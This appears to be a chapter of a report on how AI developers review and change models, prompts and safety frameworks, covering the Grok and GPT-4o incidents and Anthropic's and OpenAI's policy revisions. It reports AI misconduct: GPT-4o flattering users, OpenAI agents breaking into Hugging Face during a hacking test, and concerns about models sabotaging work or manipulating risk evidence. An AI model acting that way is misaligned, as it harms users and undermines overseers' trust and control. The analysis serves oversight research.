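Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Knight Capital's old trading code had come back into use in much the same way.

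xAI removed instructions in a series of experiments to find the ones responsible. It blamed a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and two others telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". The last two sound harmless, and a reviewer who only read them might well have approved them. In a thread full of hate speech, however, they led Grok to join in. xAI could have caught this before release by testing the finished bot on hostile threads. Such a test would have worked even if nobody knew that the old instructions were back.

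The faulty update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said its staff had noticed the bad responses that morning, so Grok apparently kept replying for about three hours or more after they knew. This is a poor result for a company that had promised constant monitoring in May. xAI did not say who approved the update or whether anyone reviewed it. In May it had also promised a check on edits to the prompt, but that check may not have covered a change to other code that altered which instructions Grok received.

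Observers first suspected a different change. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison also guessed this was the cause. After xAI published its own explanation, he checked the GitHub history and found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. The public had therefore been reviewing an incomplete copy of Grok's instructions. Willison noted that xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged it to automate this.

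He also quoted another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could fully explain the behaviour, since small prompt edits do not make other companies' models act like Nazis. If Bicking is right, Grok's training had left it with weak resistance to such instructions, and only the prompt had been preventing the behaviour. Reviewers need to test a prompt edit on the model that will use it, because an edit that is trivial for one model can be dangerous for another.

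### Whether xAI kept its promises

Publishing its system prompts worked well for xAI at first. In mid-July, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, which anyone could read on GitHub. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts. It also found that Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models.

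xAI then stopped updating its published prompts. In autumn 2025, its GitHub page listed the latest change to the prompt collection as 2 September. A year later, the page, now under the name SpaceXAI, listed it as 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects there as recently as 10 September 2026. The company released new models in the meantime, and xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page lists Grok 4.6 arriving on several other companies' platforms in August 2026. Grok's prompts are very unlikely to have stayed the same for almost ten months. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI developer publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

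Outsiders cannot check the other two promises in the same way. They cannot see when xAI's internal review requirement works, and their best evidence about the monitoring is the July failure.

Two disputes in 2026 show how the missing records would be useful. Asato, a British lawmaker, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), her lawyers allege that the company weakened earlier safety filters and that Grok's system prompt instructed it to "assume good intent" and placed "no restrictions" on adult sexual content. GDN Online reports that the prompts her lawyers cite also instructed Grok not to help people who were clearly trying to commit crimes. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Musk responded to the wider scandal over such images by saying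 that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that xAI fixes the bug if someone manipulates Grok into doing so.

If her lawyers have quoted the prompt correctly, somebody at xAI chose that wording, which makes this unlike the edit of May 2025. A published prompt would show what the instructions were and when they changed, but not who approved them, what objections anyone raised or what tests were done beforehand, which a court or regulator would most want to know.

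The other dispute, about privacy, began in July 2026, when a researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading users' entire code collections to the company's servers. Within hours xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers, without a new version of the tool or an official notice, according to iXBT's *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026). Musk later promised to delete the uploaded data, and xAI published the tool's code as a single release with no history of earlier changes, but Willison had still seen no official explanation of why the tool had uploaded everything. xAI was clearly right to stop the uploads, but a company that can switch off a harmful function this quietly can switch off a safeguard in the same way, and users would have no record of either change.

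### How a flattering update passed review at OpenAI

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 followed a full review. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

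OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the review. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The FDA asks makers of medical AI to assess the combined effect of planned changes because changes can interact in this way.

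Before release, the update went through four kinds of check:

- *Offline evaluations* ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and so on.
- *Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured some other problems, such as deception, mainly to track progress.
- *Expert testers* talked to the model at length and judged how it behaved. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
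- *A/B tests* gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one.

The offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it released it because users had responded well.

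### Why the favourable numbers won

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. But the Model Behavior team, responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

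The A/B test could not have settled this disagreement. Many users enjoy sycophancy, at least for a while, so a flattering model will tend to do well in a test of what users enjoy. Testing HH on ten times as many people would probably have made the case for it look stronger. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to welcome the results, since people who return more often are more likely to pay. Even a company that cared about safety could make the mistake of treating such results as evidence that the model was good.

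The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Testers have different tastes, and a company that let any vague unease stop a release would seldom release anything. It would help to know how often the same testers had objected to updates that turned out well, but OpenAI did not say. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That seems right here, because the testers were judging the one quality that none of the measurements covered.

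The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers had stated their objection. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the release. If that order is correct, staff had already identified the concern as sycophancy, and OpenAI could have tested for it, as Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Neither account names the person who made the final decision or mentions a written answer to the testers' concern.

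Users complained at once, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began moving all users back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was an emergency change under ITIL's definition, and a rule that delayed every edit for several days would have prolonged the harm.

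OpenAI described the late March version it rolled back to as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI had judged later updates only against the March version, a model that still flattered people too much could have passed as an improvement.

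### New launch rules, and their limits

OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch based on qualitative evidence even if the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it now promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

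None of xAI's promised remedies would have stopped OpenAI's April release. Many people at OpenAI had examined the update, so requiring a second person's approval would have added little, and nobody could have found the fault by reading a published prompt. OpenAI's new rules would not have stopped the Grok edit of May 2025 either, because the person who made it never submitted it for review. A company can prevent such a bypass with software that blocks prompt changes until a second person approves them. OpenAI's mistake is harder to prevent, because people with good metrics have to accept that a colleague's unquantified doubt may be enough to stop a release.

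OpenAI's commitment allows such a doubt to block a launch but does not specify how strong the doubt must be or who decides. The commercial pressure also returned. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and outside experts found it safer for people in distress, but some users found it cold. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

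That month Altman also said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would relax some restrictions, including the one on erotic conversations with adults. OpenAI said it would ask a newly formed council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it announced the change before the council could answer.

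## How AI developers change their own safety frameworks

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published rules for which safeguards it requires at each level of model capability. Like section 50.59 in the nuclear industry, it gives reviewers fixed criteria to apply before a risky step, such as training or releasing a model. Southern California Edison could interpret section 50.59, but only the NRC could amend it, and it had to publish a draft and take comments first. An AI developer writes its own framework and can change it. An employee who wants to train or release a model but cannot show that it meets the rules can therefore argue for changing the rules.

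Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed. Anthropic has since revised its framework eight times, and a changelog records the reasons for the changes.

### Who proposes a change and who approves it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of applying the policy) propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. It does not have to announce changes in advance or get approval from anyone outside the company.

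At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

| Decision | Proposes or recommends | Approves | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: amending the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust (consulted) |
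| Anthropic: usual risk report | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust (told afterwards) |
| Anthropic: risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Internal experts | Board and Trust must also approve | None required |
| OpenAI: safeguards for a model | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board committee (oversight) |

The *risk reports* in the table are assessments that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, with some passages removed. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto some decisions made under the policy, but it only advises on changes to the policy itself. The board could remove the veto after hearing the Trust's objections.

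The Responsible Scaling Officer also holds several roles that the US Navy would give to different people. The officer proposes amendments, interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. Anthropic limits the conflict of interest in that last role by letting staff report to someone else, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

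Risk reports also provide a baseline for individual safeguards, because they describe which ones are in place. Anthropic commits either to follow the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. If it loosened a classifier the day after publishing a report, the public might not learn of it for six months. Anthropic should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this expectation does not cover temporary changes. OSHA, by contrast, requires chemical plants to review temporary and permanent changes in the same way.

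### Rules that changed after Anthropic missed them

Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. It disclosed several small lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of capability tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, and in one area its tests could not establish the safety margin the policy called for.

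The new version extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the short interval had made teams test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. These are good reasons, and a company that never revised an unworkable rule would end up ignoring it. Anthropic also reported its lapses openly. But a company that has just missed a rule is poorly placed to judge whether the rule was too strict, because everyone involved would prefer to conclude that it was. NASA's managers likewise found reasons to accept O-ring damage each time they saw more of it.

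In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a more important promise in version 2.1 of its policy. It sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the changelog, the company decided not to keep a commitment of this kind because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic's web page on the policy's history describes the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds at each upgrade, but does not mention the dropped promise.

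Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the omission in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that the current policy had none. Anthropic had recorded the change in documents linked from its history page, but someone who read only that page would have missed it.

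### The security requirement of May 2025

Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of attacker that must not be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before the change, the list left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the framework left out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

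Anthropic argued that the ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons from an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a *universal jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards on almost any topic, than through theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they added little to the risk. It also thought the danger from AI that automates AI research came mainly from models sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

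The weak point is that a single thief could publish the weights. Anyone could then run the model without Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic could not fix this the way it can fix a jailbreak. The number of possible thieves affects how likely this is but not how bad it would be. Anthropic may still have been right that this was unlikely, though the changelog gives no estimate.

Anthropic narrowed the standard a week before the release, which makes the change harder to assess. The changelog does not show whether Anthropic could already meet the old standard. If it could, it gained little from the change, and if it could not, it changed the requirement instead of delaying the model. The amendment procedure allows such a change at any time, even when a model is finished but not yet released.

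### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with the policy's central promise, which was not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists. One describes what Anthropic plans to do on its own, and the other recommends what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself.

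Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer's models, not just its own. In its view, if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and the world could end up less safe than if it had kept going. This had not yet happened, but the company thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also promised to be more open, including by acknowledging in its risk reports when a model poses a high absolute risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable even when it decides to proceed.

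Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, was among those who argued for the change. He holds that specific commitments were the wrong strategy and that public goals work better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before breaking the old rule. But he argued that people had relied on the promise when making decisions, and that breaking it would make companies and governments less able to trust one another's commitments. In a second post, he concluded that the policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

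Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for a company whose safeguards really are better than its rivals'. Any developer can believe this about itself, though, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop. An agreement among developers would solve this problem, and Anthropic says it would prefer binding rules for everyone. But a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did was one of the few things a single company could offer to start such an agreement.

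Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a model capable of automating AI research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has "strong evidence" that all of them can make such an argument. Neither promise applies if the evidence is unclear, which it usually will be, since companies keep their unreleased models secret. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden of proof on the eve of the Challenger launch. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

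Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework on time, as its procedure required. This was the framework's largest rewrite, but its changelog entry is two sentences long and links to a separate explanation. The history page has no marked-up comparison with version 2.2, although it has one for each of the next three revisions. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the board's reasons or the Trust's advice. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic published the text, but not how thoroughly anyone challenged it. The outside review of procedural compliance that Anthropic commissions about once a year could examine this.

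### Moving a threshold as models approach it

Several of Anthropic's promises apply only to models it considers "highly capable", meaning models that could automate AI research. Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report whose public version omits important information, and its promises to delay take effect. Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold twice between April and July 2026.

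On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models of this kind.

Version 3.0 then described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 adopted the first meaning, which is harder to achieve because doubling the work put into research does not necessarily double the results. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the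 effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, which would make the effective scale grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July, version 3.4 addressed a case where AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and steady overall progress gives no sign of that. This is a fair reading of the original purpose, but a company in that position would already rely heavily on AI to do its research, and an outside review would be useful whether or not progress was accelerating. Models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, but that is a very high bar.

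Other revisions in this period tightened the policy. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text from all regular staff to at least 200.

Outside reviewers have shown why the threshold should not rest on the company's judgement alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the wording of the questions. This criticism did not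 mean that METR thought the model dangerous. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised a later METR review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

AI models are also starting to take part in these assessments. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A capable model may well find mistakes that people miss, but the policy warns that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, reviewers must consider whether models have manipulated the evidence.

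### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The revision also ended routine pre-release testing for whether a model could persuade or manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as its terms of use.

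OpenAI attached conditions to the clause on rivals. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability, such as providing a chemical weapon recipe, is already freely available from another chatbot, withholding it from OpenAI's customers protects very few people.

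Fortune reported that experts were divided over the April 2025 revision. Several praised OpenAI for updating the framework voluntarily and saw improvements. The clause on competitors is easier to defend than a general right to match them, because it requires a public admission. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, just after a rival has released something OpenAI's customers want. A second source can also add real risk, because the rival may withdraw its model or repair its safeguards, and someone blocked by one company can try the other.

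### The pause and restart of OpenAI's training

The April 2025 version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development, including training, if a model reaches Critical.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was also preparing a model called Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting its safety framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest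 planned training run, which it started on 28 August.

OpenAI deserves credit for the pause, because it lost time against its competitors by stopping expensive training. Rewriting the framework was also reasonable, since OpenAI had written the rules for Critical models before any existed. The halt was never meant to be permanent, and somebody had to decide when the new controls were good enough.

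Under the framework, however, OpenAI's leadership could make that decision without outside approval, and they also had the strongest commercial reason to resume. The restart came ten days after OpenAI said it was still rewriting the rules, so the company was setting its requirements while deciding whether it met them.

Later events suggest that an outside check would have been useful. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. That was about as long as OpenAI's pause had lasted. In October, METR reported that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. This does not prove that the restart was unsafe, because skilled testers will find gaps in almost any monitoring system. At the end of September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its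 own researchers raised safety concerns.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to send updated frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

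The California law and the EU code require developers to give notice of changes to their frameworks, but not to get approval. A developer in California can loosen its framework today and explain the change next month. This is weaker than section 50.59, but having to justify a change in public makes it harder for a company to adopt one for reasons it would be embarrassed to give. Regulators also have little basis yet for deciding which frameworks are good, and requiring approval for every amendment could delay those that improve a framework as well as those that weaken it.

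Illinois has chosen audits. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its safety framework, but if the company amends the framework first, the audit may find no violation.

Companies can also keep their legal obligations separate from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remained in force and covered practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework and says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks instead of expanding it to cover every legal duty. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, said the compliance document was weaker than the main policy and contained nothing binding on models used inside the company.

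The separation is a reasonable drafting choice because legal definitions vary by jurisdiction. But the duty to justify a change may then apply only to the narrower document. A company could weaken its voluntary framework, which contains the more demanding promises, without having to explain itself to a regulator. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including its support for SB 53.

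### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models that its employees have. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, unenforceable in court, that called for internal controls and outside auditors.

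Anthropic put its promise into effect on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

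What outside reviewers could publish was the hardest point to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over it, because the details that matter for judging a model's risk can also be trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

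Some experts doubted the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a similar conflict of interest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* pointed out that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. METR would therefore lose no income by displeasing them. In mid-October OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan.

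Unlike the Navy's technical authority, the evaluators have no vote on changes to the rules, but they may see a proposed change and the arguments for it while the company is still deciding. This addresses the main gap in Anthropic's published record, which includes the reasons that prevailed but not the objections.

### The delay Anthropic announced in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next major model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models. He said that no incident had caused the delay. He said it would give the company at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable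 ones, although safety research could start immediately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays costly.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could check the new one. Anthropic's filing for its share sale had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The blog accepted that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Its stronger criticism was that Anthropic alone decides when the pause can end and which work counts as safety research. METR's staff may now be able to check both, if their access covers training schedules and the use of new models.

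Amodei argued that voluntary steps like these were not enough. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. It would also require embedded evaluators, and testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Companies could still rewrite their own frameworks, but loosening them would not stop the regulator from banning a dangerous model.

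## What the cases show about persuasive advocates

An internal advocate seldom has to win an argument against an informed opponent. The table compares six decisions that turned out badly. The Challenger launch was not a modification, but someone still had to judge which rules applied and give consent.

| Decision | Who classified it | Who wrote the evaluation | Who could refuse | Who had to prove their case | How it got through |
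|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixborough bypass, 1974 | Nypro's managers and engineers | Nobody | The same managers | In effect, anyone with doubts | They treated it as routine plumbing |
| Challenger launch, 1986 | NASA's booster managers, who saw no need for a waiver | Thiokol's engineers | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | The engineers who opposed launching | NASA disputed the data, and Thiokol's managers reversed their advice in private |
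| San Onofre steam generators | Southern California Edison | Edison | Edison, or the NRC if it had challenged the paperwork | Edison on paper, NRC inspectors in practice | Edison decided that the criteria on physical changes did not apply |
| MCAS redesign, 2016 | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA and the Boeing employees acting for it | Boeing on paper, doubters in practice | Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system, and key officials did not hear of the redesign |
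| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Testers with doubts | Favourable user data outweighed the testers' unease |
| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | Nobody, as far as xAI has said | Nobody | xAI's reviewers | Nobody | Somebody bypassed the review |

In all six cases, no one outside the group that wanted the change decided what kind of change it was. Only the Challenger and GPT-4o decisions depended on an open dispute about the merits, and in both the doubters had to make the case for stopping. The six cases show how reviews fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because inquiries investigate disasters and not the thousands of changes that went well.

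### What written criteria can do

A written criterion is most useful when people set it before they know which answer it will favour. For example, the maker of the feeding-tube software has little to argue about if a retrained model misses its preset threshold. By contrast, OpenAI's expert testers had no sycophancy test to cite, so they had only an impression to set against good user ratings.

An advocate who cannot dispute a criterion can still dispute whether it applies or which inputs to use when applying it. Edison judged seven of the eight criteria in section 50.59 not applicable, and Boeing chose the severity rating that determined which limit MCAS had to meet. Before the Challenger launch, Mulloy and McDonald interpreted the same temperature limit in opposite ways.

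Written criteria at least narrow the dispute. Two NRC specialists could fault Edison's screening from the document alone because they knew which questions Edison should have answered. They did so only after the plant had failed, so written criteria also need a reader who is willing and able to apply them in time.

### Whether the approver's independence matters more

Working for someone who wants a favourable answer can shift a professional's judgement, even when no money is at stake. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, and the others 21 per cent.

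The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The difference in approvals was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

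A second experiment tested whether people can set such a role aside. In groups of four, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents also gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had set. The estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. On average, the agents thought their role had moved their estimate by less than $1 million.

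How agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. In a third experiment, neither did getting to know the client. Each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect. But agents on a fixed fee were biased too, which suggests that removing a reviewer's financial stake will not be enough if the reviewer still works for one side. Penalties for dishonesty will not help much either, because the agents apparently believed their estimates. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction.

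The historical cases only partly support the claim that independence matters more than paperwork. The Navy's record under SUBSAFE is consistent with the value of independence. But the NRC inspectors at San Onofre, who were independent of Edison, lacked the experience and time to find the gaps, and the FAA officials who let Boeing take MCAS out of the pilots' manual were independent of Boeing but did not know about the redesign. Independence lets an approver refuse, but the approver also needs an accurate record and enough expertise to see what is missing from it.

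### Accountability and dissent

Reviewers are also influenced by the people they expect to answer to. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to justify a decision reduces bias, has no effect or increases it. Tetlock later told *Government Executive* (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The kind that helps starts before people have decided, and makes them answerable to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know.

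*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes the theory behind this. People who know their audience's view tend to move towards it, because that takes the least effort. People who do not know it have to anticipate objections, which makes them more critical of their own reasoning. People who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it. By this account, Thiokol's managers were badly placed, because they knew their customer was unhappy with the advice not to launch.

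The laboratory findings may not fully apply at work. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy, and the effects differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Accountability sometimes led staff to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. A safety reviewer who answers to both a regulator and a product team could easily do the same.

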